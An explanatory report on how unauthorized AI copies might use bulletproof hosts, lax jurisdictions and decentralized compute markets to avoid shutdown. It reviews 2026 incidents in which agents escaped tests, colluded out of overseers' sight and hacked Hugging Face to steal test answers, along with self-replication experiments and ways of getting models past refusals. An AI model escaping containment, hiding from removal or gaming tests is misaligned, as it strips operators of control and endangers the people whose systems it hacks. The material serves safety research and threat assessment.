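# Bulletproof hosting, permissive jurisdictions and decentralized compute as havens for unauthorized AI copies

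## What an unauthorized AI copy needs, and the three kinds of haven

Bulletproof hosting providers rent out servers or internet addresses and promise to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Their customers send spam, run phishing sites and control networks of hacked computers. Researchers took up the subject in 2006, when a team at the internet company VeriSign described the Russian Business Network, a provider whose customers included a phishing group behind scams worth about $150 million.

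AI safety researchers have a newer reason to study such places. A trained AI model is a file, and whoever holds the file can copy it and run it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list autonomous replication (a system copying itself to other machines without help) among the dangerous capabilities of AI, alongside deception and power seeking. They point out that a system good at writing code might also write the code to replicate itself. The copy would still depend on the people who own the computer it runs on, supply the electricity and provide the internet connection. Any of them could shut it down, so it would last only where none of them chose to.

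A haven is a place where someone can rent or use computers with little risk that complaints, courts or police will stop them. The three candidates are bulletproof hosts, states that do not act against online crime, and markets where strangers rent out their processors for cryptocurrency.

### What counts as an unauthorized copy

An unauthorized copy is a running instance of an AI model that no person or organization entitled to run it has approved or can switch off. Both conditions must hold. A model that misbehaves inside its developer's data center does not qualify, because the developer can cut the power. A stolen model file does not qualify until somebody runs it.

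*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, defines "loss of control" as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorized limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the results. An unauthorized copy in a haven would be one way to reach that state, but an operator can also lose control of a system on its own premises by failing to notice what the system is doing.

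### What a copy needs

A copy needs the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. It also needs processors with enough memory to hold them, which most of the world's computers lack. The memory required is roughly the number of parameters (the numbers in the file) times the bytes each one takes up. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, so it needs two data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which leaves a little room for the text the model is working on. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need thirteen such chips, with fast links between them. These machines are expensive, and their owners tend to know what the machines are doing at any hour.

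An unauthorized copy also needs a network connection. Without one, it could keep computing, but it could not earn anything, receive instructions or move elsewhere. But the connection exposes the copy, because every connected machine has an internet address, which anyone filing a complaint needs.

Somebody has to pay for all this, or the copy has to use someone else's access, such as a hijacked cloud account. Stolen access is cheap but tends not to last, because the account holder gets the bill.

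Finally, a copy needs time before someone removes it. If a copy sets up *r* new copies a day and runs for *T* days on average, it leaves an average of *r × T* successors. The number of copies tends to grow if this product is above one, and the copies die out if it is below one. At one new copy every ten days, the population halves with each generation if copies last five days on average, and doubles if they last twenty. A haven mainly helps by increasing *T*. It doesn't supply the weights, and it may or may not have the right processors.

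### What has happened so far

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four kinds of event that public discussion in 2026 grouped together as "rogue AI". Breaking in means gaining unauthorized access to somebody else's system. Breaking out means getting past the barriers a developer has set up to confine the AI. Full escape, the case that matters for havens, means the AI keeps running where its developer can no longer stop it. Insider infiltration means an AI works against an organization from a trusted position within it. Writing on 9 October 2026, Sourbut held that breaking in and breaking out had both happened, and that full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical but "perhaps nearby".

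The running example is an incident from the spring and summer of 2026, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. In Sourbut's terms, this was a breakout followed by a break-in. It was not a full escape, so it produced no unauthorized copy in the sense used here.

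The incident does show how slow detection can be. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later, according to Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*. OpenAI's later account begins in May. The agents coordinated their attack, which lasted several days, on an unsanctioned shared message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that the agents were colluding, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). The Center for AI Safety says the models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realized. On either account, OpenAI was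 slow to see what was running on its own machines despite having full access to them, and a hosting firm that rents to thousands of strangers sees much less.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Miner, and found six (about four in 100,000), making up three incidents, in which its model Claude had reached the live systems of real organizations. Claude was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access, so there was little containment to escape. The Center for AI Safety's claim that Anthropic's models "have escaped too" therefore seems too strong. Claude's conduct was still a problem, because in one of the incidents it eventually recognized that the system was real and carried on.

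Sources disagree about whether to call any of this "rogue". Scientific American quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, who denies that the OpenAI agent was really running amok, and an expert in Fortune (2026) says the agents in the Anthropic case were doing what people had told them to do. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) takes a more serious view and puts three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on the institute's scale of loss of control, stressing that no one had specifically authorized the actions. The distinction matters little for havens, because a copy that follows a badly worded instruction needs the same processors as one that pursues its own aims, and a host can disconnect either.

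As of late November 2026, no one appears to have confirmed a self-sustaining copy outside a test. Models have copied themselves in controlled experiments, but as of October Sourbut knew of no full escape. Miner, writing on 30 November, sorted the year's "escaped AI" headlines into four categories: agents that broke containment, misconfigured tests, coding assistants whose output a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, and a controlled study with decoys. None involved a self-sustaining copy. The lack of confirmed cases is decent evidence against a large or conspicuous population of copies, which would have drawn complaints, but weak evidence against a single inconspicuous one, given how long the OpenAI agents went unnoticed.

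### Four ways a copy could arise

**Stolen weights.** A spy, a criminal or a dishonest employee steals a model's weights and runs them. The thief can switch the copy off but has no right to run it, so the copy is unauthorized from the start. It also has a human sponsor who can find and pay for machines. If the sponsor is a government with its own data centers, the copy may not need a haven.

**Escape from a developer.** The model gets its own weights out and sets itself up elsewhere, which Sourbut calls full escape. This looks like the hardest route because the model must first move a very large file out of a company that has strong reasons to watch for that, and the copy must then find everything on the list of needs for itself.

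**A downloaded model that a person sets loose.** Anyone can download an open-weight model, so this case requires no theft or escape. The Center for AI Safety notes that developers can fix weaknesses in closed models as they come to light but have very little control over how people use open ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* raises the same concern. The person who downloads the model is usually entitled to run it and has approved the first run. The unauthorized copies are the ones the program sets up after that person has lost or discarded the means to stop it.

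**An agent that moves its instructions between commercial models** needs no model weights of its own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus two layers of ordinary software: a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and a scaffold, which supplies tools and memory. The software, stored notes and passwords can stay the same while the model changes. An agent could therefore rent a model from one AI company this week and from another the next, and keep only a small, cheap server of its own.

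Some evidence suggests that instructions an agent writes can outlast its run. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) discusses a technical report on tests in which one agent left behind accounts and directions for reusing them, and later agents found and used both. The tests ran for a limited time and people kept starting new agents, so this falls well short of an agent that keeps itself going.

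This kind of agent also fits the definition most loosely, since each AI company has agreed to serve the account it sees. It belongs here because no single company can shut it down. If one company closes the agent's account, the agent can open another elsewhere. Reid and colleagues worry about a similar setting, in which agents persist on public infrastructure with no central authority over them, and they list replicating populations of agents among the possible failures.

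A copy that runs its own weights needs a haven with racks of specialized chips, while an agent that rents its model needs only part of an ordinary server, which any bulletproof host can sell.

### How a complaint ends a tenancy

Hosting firms do not normally inspect what their customers run. A customer who rents a dedicated server can run almost anything on it, and the host learns of trouble from outsiders.

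Suppose a program on a rented server starts guessing passwords at a bank. The bank's security staff note the time and the internet address the attempts come from. They look up the address in a public registry, which lists the company that holds it and usually a contact for abuse reports. They then send that company their logs. The host matches the address and time to a customer account. It may pass the complaint on with a deadline for a reply or, in a serious case, suspend the server at once. If the customer does not answer or the abuse continues, the host closes the account, which stops whatever was running there.

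Most hosts do this because their terms forbid abuse and ignoring complaints costs them money. Spamhaus, a nonprofit that tracks online abuse, publishes lists of bad addresses, and many email services and networks refuse traffic from those addresses. If a host tolerates one abusive customer, its honest customers' email can be blocked too.

When a host refuses to act, the bank can turn to the police, the courts or the upstream provider, the larger network that connects the host to the rest of the internet. In November 2008 two upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut off McColo, a hosting firm that by one estimate accounted for more than 75% of the world's spam. They acted after a *Washington Post* reporter published evidence against it, without waiting for a court.

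The process depends on someone having a reason to complain, so a copy that earned money by translating documents and attacked no one might never trigger it. Even if someone did complain, the host would not normally learn that the customer is an AI system, because it sees only an account, a payment and a log of bad traffic.

### Where the three havens break the chain

With bulletproof hosting, the chain breaks at the host, which ignores the complaint or moves the customer to a new address. Media Land, a firm in St. Petersburg, is a recent example. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned it in November 2025, and the US Treasury said it had hosted ransomware gangs and criminal marketplaces. Upstream providers can still disconnect such a firm, and many networks are reluctant to connect to one at all.

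A permissive jurisdiction is a state that will not or cannot act against certain online crime committed from its territory, so enforcement fails at the police and the courts. Russia is the usual example. In February 2025 the same three governments sanctioned Zservers, a host in the Russian city of Barnaul, and two of its administrators, for leasing addresses to affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit. Sanctions make it harder to do business with a foreign firm, but somebody with authority in Russia has to act before a server in Barnaul is switched off. Zservers was also a bulletproof host, and the two kinds of haven often occur together, though not always. The bulletproof host CyberBunker ran its servers from a former military bunker in Germany, which does enforce its laws, and German police raided it in September 2019.

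In a decentralized compute market, many independent owners rent out processors, usually through software that matches them with customers and takes payment in cryptocurrency. On Akash Network, for example, a customer describes a job and owners of machines bid to run it. A complaint may reach the owner of one machine, who can drop the job, but the customer can then place it with another owner. An ordinary host can connect an address to a customer and shut that customer out, but in a decentralized market there may be no single company with both the records and the power to do so.

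### Doing without a haven

A copy could also hide among the ordinary customers of a large cloud company, which has the reliable connections and the many chips that a large model needs. The copy would have to get past any rules requiring the provider to verify its customers' identities, and then avoid complaints. Fortune reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found agents creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and wiping the evidence. The fake profiles are relevant to identity checks, though a fake profile on a website is easier to make than an identity that survives a check against official documents. A copy that attacked service providers might also fail to stay hidden, because such attacks lead to complaints.

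The other option is to run on hacked devices, where there is no rent to pay and no hosting company to receive complaints. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour, by Miner's account. That software was not a copy of Claude, and most hacked devices are home routers, cameras and office computers with a small fraction of the memory that a large model needs. A model could in principle be split across many of them, but the slow connections between them would make it run very slowly. Hacked devices would be much better suited to an agent that rents its model, since it only has to keep a small program running.

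Either alternative could make havens less important. A copy that behaves well enough to avoid complaints gains little from a host that ignores them, and it would have to give up better hardware to move there. Havens matter most for a copy that attacks, defrauds or spams people to fund itself, or one that investigators are already looking for.

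## Arguments about whether havens would keep rogue copies alive

Researchers disagree about whether governments could remove every unauthorized copy of an AI model once copies had begun to spread, and about how much havens would matter. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, trace the scenario to METR, which in 2024 introduced "rogue replication" as a distinct class of threat in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. There is no confirmed case to study, so both sides reason from what they know about chips, money and detection.

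### The case that removal would fail

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases the answer on the difference between training a model and running it (inference). Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a single cluster of only a few. A government can police training by watching large data centers. To police inference, it would also have to watch small clusters, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

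Deleting the model would not settle the matter, because the developer could not prove to anyone else that every copy was gone. An ordinary training run spreads the weights across many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so numerous copies exist before the model is finished. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The developer might want to keep a copy, and a thief might have taken one before anyone started watching. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

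Some hardware also goes untracked. Smuggled chips leave few formal records, and some governments might stockpile chips before a ban or keep them in military sites that inspectors can't enter. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a small number of states that refuse to cooperate. But if those states had enough untracked chips, tracking could become infeasible.

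Barnett concludes from these premises that shutting down a dangerous model that can acquire computers, copy itself and adapt to shutdown attempts "could prove extraordinarily difficult", and considers the release of autonomous models almost impossible to reverse. In a report, the research organization RAND explored extreme countermeasures, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

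The argument about deletion is strong, but it concerns files, and a file has to be running to count as an unauthorized copy. Because deletion is difficult, no removal is certain to be final. Whether copies would keep running in the meantime depends on the untracked hardware, and Barnett states a condition about that hardware without estimating how much exists. A state that hides chips from inspectors also differs somewhat from one that tolerates online crime. It would probably guard a secret stockpile closely and might be no more willing than anyone else to let a stranger's program run on it.

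In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) had already compared such an AI to an endemic virus, which only has to persist in one place to spread again. Segerie put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% if an AI could both replicate and fully adapt, including by hiding. Segerie thought early versions would probably be "very dumb" and people could stop them if they caused too much disruption. Much of the opposing case appears in replies to the post on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers debate.

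### Paying for computers without being noticed

Segerie reasoned that if a chip costs $1 an hour to rent and an AI can steadily earn $1 an hour, the AI can pay for itself and use any extra earnings to pay for more copies. One commenter objected that AIs of roughly human ability would have to do this at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off people trying to detect them, with far less computing power than the leading companies have.

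In the strongest version of this objection, the critic granted that it is hard to stop rogue copies from earning money through crime, but argued that it is relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing. A scammer can look for victims in any country, whereas suitable chips come from fewer sellers, and governments can make those sellers check who their customers are.

The critic also thought that the copies would become easier to detect and shut down as their labor grew. Each extra copy needs another payment and another internet address, and investigators who find one copy learn what to look for in the rest. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, likewise expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect because of the model's size, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Air and colleagues list signs a defender could look for, including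 large file transfers, unusual chip use and network scanning. They add that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models, which makes the signs much less useful in the places best suited to running a copy.

Other commenters doubted that anyone could cut off the supply of chips. They argued that untracked chips were already scattered around the world, that intermediaries could buy more, and that a few countries with laxer rules would be enough to keep chips available. One commenter reported renting three machines with eight data-center chips each the previous week without any identity check. This single anecdote shows that not all sellers were checking, but it doesn't refute the critic's claim, which was about what governments could do if they tried.

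One commenter suggested that a population of rogue copies could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that detecting one would not expose the others. The commenter pointed to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived determined efforts to eliminate them. But the commenter also allowed that rogue AIs might never hold even 5% of the world's chips and might not be able to cause significant damage.

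The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The critic disputes that a large and powerful population could last, while the other side argues that a small one could survive efforts to remove it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rate a loss of control by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and separately by its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). In these terms, a dozen copies in a haven that earn enough to pay for their hosting would be persistent but not severe.

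Identity checks would still hurt such a population. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal system for registering and supervising AI agents, and concedes that none of its mechanisms can stop someone from copying an open-weight model onto outside hardware. But the mechanisms would reduce what such a copy can obtain from people and agents inside the system. A copy that needs servers would probably find fewer sellers and face higher prices.

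Another commenter argued that companies running AI agents legally would offer the same services, pushing the price of AI work down toward the cost of the computing. A copy renting from a host that charges extra for ignoring complaints could not match that price and still pay its bills. It would be under pressure to turn to crime, which brings the complaints that make the expensive host necessary. If this is right, a copy would struggle to sustain either a haven or a criminal income without the other.

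How hard people would look for rogue copies is also uncertain. One commenter estimated a roughly 60% chance that humanity would respond by hunting down all autonomous AIs, which leaves a substantial chance of a half-hearted effort.

### The case that havens matter little

Some people worry about AI copies that would never need a haven. According to Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026), Anthropic warned in October 2026 that AI would soon copy itself and spread beyond data centers. The company described a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under common control, with "no centralised point to shut off". Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) also quotes an expert who detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*,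 considers the threat less novel than it seems. Criminals have run botnets for decades, and many of those also had no central point to shut off.

Few hijacked devices would have enough memory for a large model. Air and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable chips so far. They think the likely bottleneck for self-replication in the wild is finding reachable, vulnerable servers with those chips. This should become easier as capable models shrink and more organizations install the chips, so small models will be able to do without havens sooner than large ones.

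An agent that rents its model from an AI company faces no such limit. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post, discusses agents of this kind that are built on open-source systems like OpenClaw and can replicate by copying a few text files. The post does not present them as a likely existential threat, but predicts that they will be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses.

One participant in the discussion of this idea pointed out that such an agent could also switch to an open-weight model if AI companies cut it off. Another replied that open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, which gave the few companies selling good models a powerful way to intervene. That reply was reasonable in early 2026 but gets weaker as open-weight models improve. The companies would also have to act together. The limits that Reid and colleagues suggest, such as caps on spending and the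 number of agents, have to be in place before the agents get out.

Copies can also run outside havens, but a hijacked server is usable only until its owner notices, and access to a rented model lasts only until the company closes the account. A good haven might last for months. How much havens matter then depends on how much a few long-lived copies can help a larger number of short-lived ones.

### A model of copying and removal

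A simple calculation shows how the two groups interact. Let *x* be the number of copies outside havens. Each one starts new copies at a rate of *b* a day, and hosts, victims and police together remove copies at a rate of *d* a day. There are also *N* copies in havens, which nobody removes, and each of these starts *m* outside copies a day. The outside population then changes at the rate

*dx/dt = mN + bx − dx*

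If *d* is larger than *b*, the population settles where arrivals and removals balance, at

*x = mN / (d − b)*

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10 haven copies, each starting one outside copy a day, with *b* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5. An outside copy lasts two days on average and leaves 0.2 successors, so the outside copies would quickly die out on their own. With the havens running, their number settles at 10 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 25. Every day the havens add 10 copies, the outside copies add 2.5, and the defenders remove 12.5. The defenders could remove more than 4,500 copies a year without reducing the number outside.

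If the havens close and their copies disappear, the outside population halves about every 1.7 days (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.4) and falls below one after about eight days.

| Change to the example | Outside copies while havens run | After the havens close |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | Halve every 1.7 days |
| Removal twice as fast (*d* = 1) | 11 | Halve every 0.8 days |
| One haven copy instead of ten (*N* = 1) | 2.5 | Halve every 1.7 days |
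| Faster copying outside (*b* = 0.4) | 100 | Halve every 6.9 days |
| Copying outpaces removal (*b* = 0.6) | No limit | Double every 6.9 days |

Faster removal lowers the average but can't bring it to zero while a haven is still sending out copies. In the last row, closing the havens hardly matters, because the outside copies can sustain themselves. People who think havens are decisive and people who think they are irrelevant may be assuming different values of *b* and *d*.

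Some figures from Air and colleagues point toward that last row. In their tests each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 estimate they cite puts the median time for a company to detect an intrusion at ten days. If both figures held on the open internet, copying would far outpace removal. But the researchers gave their agents vulnerable target machines with suitable chips, and a copy in the wild would have to find its own, so its *b* could be far lower.

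Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, analyzes a very similar model that moves in steps, one generation at a time. A fixed share of the unauthorized population carries over into each generation, and an outside source adds new members. A steady inflow produces a steady population, and with no inflow the population declines geometrically. (Taking one day as a step, the example above carries over 60% of its copies and adds 10, which again gives 25.)

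In the main version of Cadotte's model, the source is an authorized population that occasionally produces unauthorized copies. If the authorized population keeps growing, the unauthorized one eventually grows at the same rate, even though every escaped lineage is dying out. Closing all the havens would therefore not eliminate unauthorized copies if new ones kept escaping or people kept releasing them. In the example, two new releases a day would maintain five outside copies without any haven.

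The calculation leaves out money and holds *N* and *b* constant, although every copy has to pay for its computer or steal access to one. If the outside copies earned the money for the haven's rent, removing them faster would eventually empty the haven too. Such dependence can also help the copies. In Cadotte's example, two lineages each shrink by a quarter every generation when alone, but copy themselves faster when the other is around. Starting with one member each, they have about 128 members in total after 15 generations.

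The calculation also leaves out hardware limits. A population of copies cannot keep doubling after it runs out of suitable machines, and a haven with few chips can support only a few copies of a large model. The calculation does not account for customers who move to another haven when theirs is closed. Studies of past takedowns can help estimate how many would.

Learning is harder to allow for because it can raise or lower *d*. Defenders who have found one copy can find similar ones faster, but copies that record what got others removed can avoid the same mistakes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models AI populations whose offspring inherit improvements their parents acquired, and examines how this changes the speed of adaptation.

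### What removal selects for

Removal also raises the share of surviving copies that are in havens. Suppose 10 of 100 copies happen to be in havens, and defenders remove the other 90 at the rate used above. If nobody starts new copies, about three of those 90 are still running after a week. The havens' share has then risen from 10% to more than three quarters, although no copy has learned or changed anything.

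Grey and Segerie expect copies that evade detection, earn money or resist interference to outcompete and replace the others. Cadotte compares this to the effect of antibiotics, which can clear susceptible bacteria and leave resistant strains to cause later infections. If the comparison holds, each round of removal would leave copies better at finding havens than the ones before.

Selection would make rogue copies better at finding havens only if the copies differ in some way that affects how well they find them, their successors inherit the difference, and the better searchers survive longer or leave more successors. Havens can cause the unequal survival, but they don't create the differences or make them heritable. If ten identical copies try hosts at random and one lands on a host that ignores complaints, that copy was lucky, and its successors will be no better at searching than it was.

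Copying a weight file is exact, as Hintze points out, so a model that reproduces only this way replicates but does not evolve. The study also tested methods that introduce variation, using tiny models of up to about 1.2 million parameters. Each model wrote a program to train its successor, and its mistakes became mutations. In the first version, every mutation broke the program. After the researchers added text that the program copied but never ran, one harmless mutation passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring. Reproducing by teaching a successor remains technically and economically infeasible for large models. The study did not test copying the weights and then fine-tuning them.

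However, an agent's instructions, tools and notes can vary while its weights stay the same. If one copy records which hosts ignored complaints about it and passes the file to its successors, they start with an advantage over other copies, and all the conditions are met. A copy can also pass on its haven directly by starting its successors on the same server, at least until the server is full.

An agent could also rewrite its instructions on purpose, which would be faster than waiting for useful random changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this as a directed walk through possible programs, whereas standard biological models use random changes. But it assumes that humans control the measure of fitness, and a population in a haven would have escaped that control.

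Critics in the online debates doubt that any of this would help the copies much. One said the broader claim that natural selection favors AIs over humans is fairly weak. Another pointed out that many evolutionary lineages go extinct, and that much depends on how the average altered copy compares with the original. A copy that corrupts its own instructions is more likely to stop working than to find a better host.

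It is also unclear whether selection would favor havens in particular, since a copy that draws no complaints can survive without one. If removal did drive most survivors into a few havens, investigators would have fewer places to search, and one successful raid could remove a large part of the population.

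## Experiments on AI systems copying themselves

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether AI models can copy themselves to other computers. Most of them told a model to do this on a closed network and counted how often it succeeded. These experiments are useful evidence about how fast copies could start new ones, but much weaker evidence about how long the copies would last, because hardly anyone tried to remove them.

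### Separate skills and complete runs

The usual baseline is RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in April 2025. It divides autonomous replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, setting up a copy on other computers, and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families.

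The scoring was generous because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would reach 50%. Ten attempts may be realistic for a copy that has rented a server from a host that ignores complaints, since a failed installation there wastes only time and rent, but on a hacked server each failure gives the owner another chance to notice the intrusion.

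RepliBench also tested the skills separately, whereas a copy would need them in sequence. If it had a 50% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 6% of the time. But scores on such tests have risen quickly. According to Air and colleagues, self-replication scores in the UK AI Security Institute's own evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

In 2025, Pan and colleagues tested the copying process from start to finish, giving models direct access to the second computer so that they didn't have to hack it. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself in 70% of attempts. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 out of 32 systems succeeded. A customer who rents a server gets much the same access, because the host provides the login. So open-weight models available by early 2025 could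 already install themselves on a server in a haven, provided somebody had found and paid for a suitable one.

### Breaking into a server and moving in

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research also required agents to break into a server. In more than 1,000 runs, an agent had to find a weakness in a web application, extract a login, take control of the server, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

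The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay on their developers' servers. The researchers instead gave Claude and GPT the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install, a transfer of about 119 gigabytes. Claude Opus 4.6 installed the Qwen model 81% of the time, which does not show whether it could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy | Working copies per server controlled |
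|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) | 57% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never left a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of the runs it did not refuse.

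The older Claude models hacked the server without trouble. Opus 4 took control of it every time but transferred the weights in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 usually transferred the weights but then failed to get the copy to answer. Opus 4.6 improved on these models mostly in installation, which is also the step a copy would need on a rented server. The last column of the table is therefore more relevant to a copy moving into a haven, though it is based on few runs.

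All of these rates leave out refusals. With refusals included, the success rate was about 7% for Qwen3.5-122B, which refused 77 of 124 times, and about 15% for GPT-5.4. But refusals are a weak barrier. The Qwen models often stopped refusing when the researchers presented the task as a hacking contest or a safety test, and anyone who has the weights of an open model can train the refusals away.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and its successors continued to Finland and then India, exploiting a different weakness each time. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, after which the researchers ended the test. At the 33% success rate for a single step, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. The chain is good evidence that a copy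 can inherit everything it needs to continue, but it doesn't show how reliably copies would spread. It also shows that a copy can cross a border as easily as it can move between two machines in one country. A copy with a login for a suitable server in a permissive jurisdiction could probably get there within about an hour.

The servers were easy targets. Each had one planted weakness and no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored its login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds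 of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. Both objections apply to the networks a copy breaks into, but they matter less once it reaches a haven, because a host that ignores fraud reports has little reason to investigate a large upload.

### A worm that brings its own model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on a larger network. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 to work out a separate attack on each machine. Ordinary worms instead exploit a fixed list of weaknesses, so repairing those weaknesses stops them.

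The researchers released the worm 15 times into a simulated company network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. The worm also read published descriptions of three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended, and exploited them. A few times, it rewrote its own code to get past local security controls.

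The model needed a data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. When the worm hacked a machine with one, it installed the model there. Copies on weaker machines sent prompts to that model and acted on its output. At the start of each run, the worm controlled no chips inside the network, so it used chips outside it, which represented machines the worm had hacked earlier.

Those outside machines could be rented servers in a haven. A few servers with good chips would then run the model for a much larger number of cheap hacked machines, and the haven would protect the hardest part to replace. Guan and colleagues say the worm has no single point of failure, because requests go to another chip when one disappears. But if defenders disconnected all the chips, the other copies would have no model to use.

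The worm also doesn't need a haven, because it runs on stolen computing power and each new infection costs the attacker nothing. But every machine in the test had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran active defense software. The worm was also deliberately built without features that would have made it hard to detect or remove. The 62% figure therefore measures spread when nobody is removing copies, and doesn't show whether the worm could spread faster than defenders could find and remove it.

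### Small models on household devices

Anthropic based its October 2026 warning about self-replicating AI on experiments by two of its researchers, who tested whether copies could run without data-center chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) combined several tests and considered devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes.

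In one experiment on memory, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, at about $55 apiece, and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives the model's speed as 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, at which a 500-token answer would take 21 minutes. The researchers set up the model by hand, so it did not copy itself.

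In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to install and run a second model on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) describes a related test in which, when one agent got stuck, a new one took over with its notes. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. This is direct evidence for one condition of the selection argument, that copies can pass on what they have learned without any change to their weights. Advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, because the small model could not produce useful questions.

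The test closest to actual replication used eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. An agent starting on one of them had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the only open-weight model to complete every step was GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials, and seven in the other. Smaller models could do individual steps but failed to complete the full sequence.

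Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, and that small replicators might be possible soon after. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect and to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay".

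### The critics and the forecast

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's testing software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target devices required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, yet it "failed to demonstrate the headline". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records another objection, that the model controlling the spread ran somewhere else.

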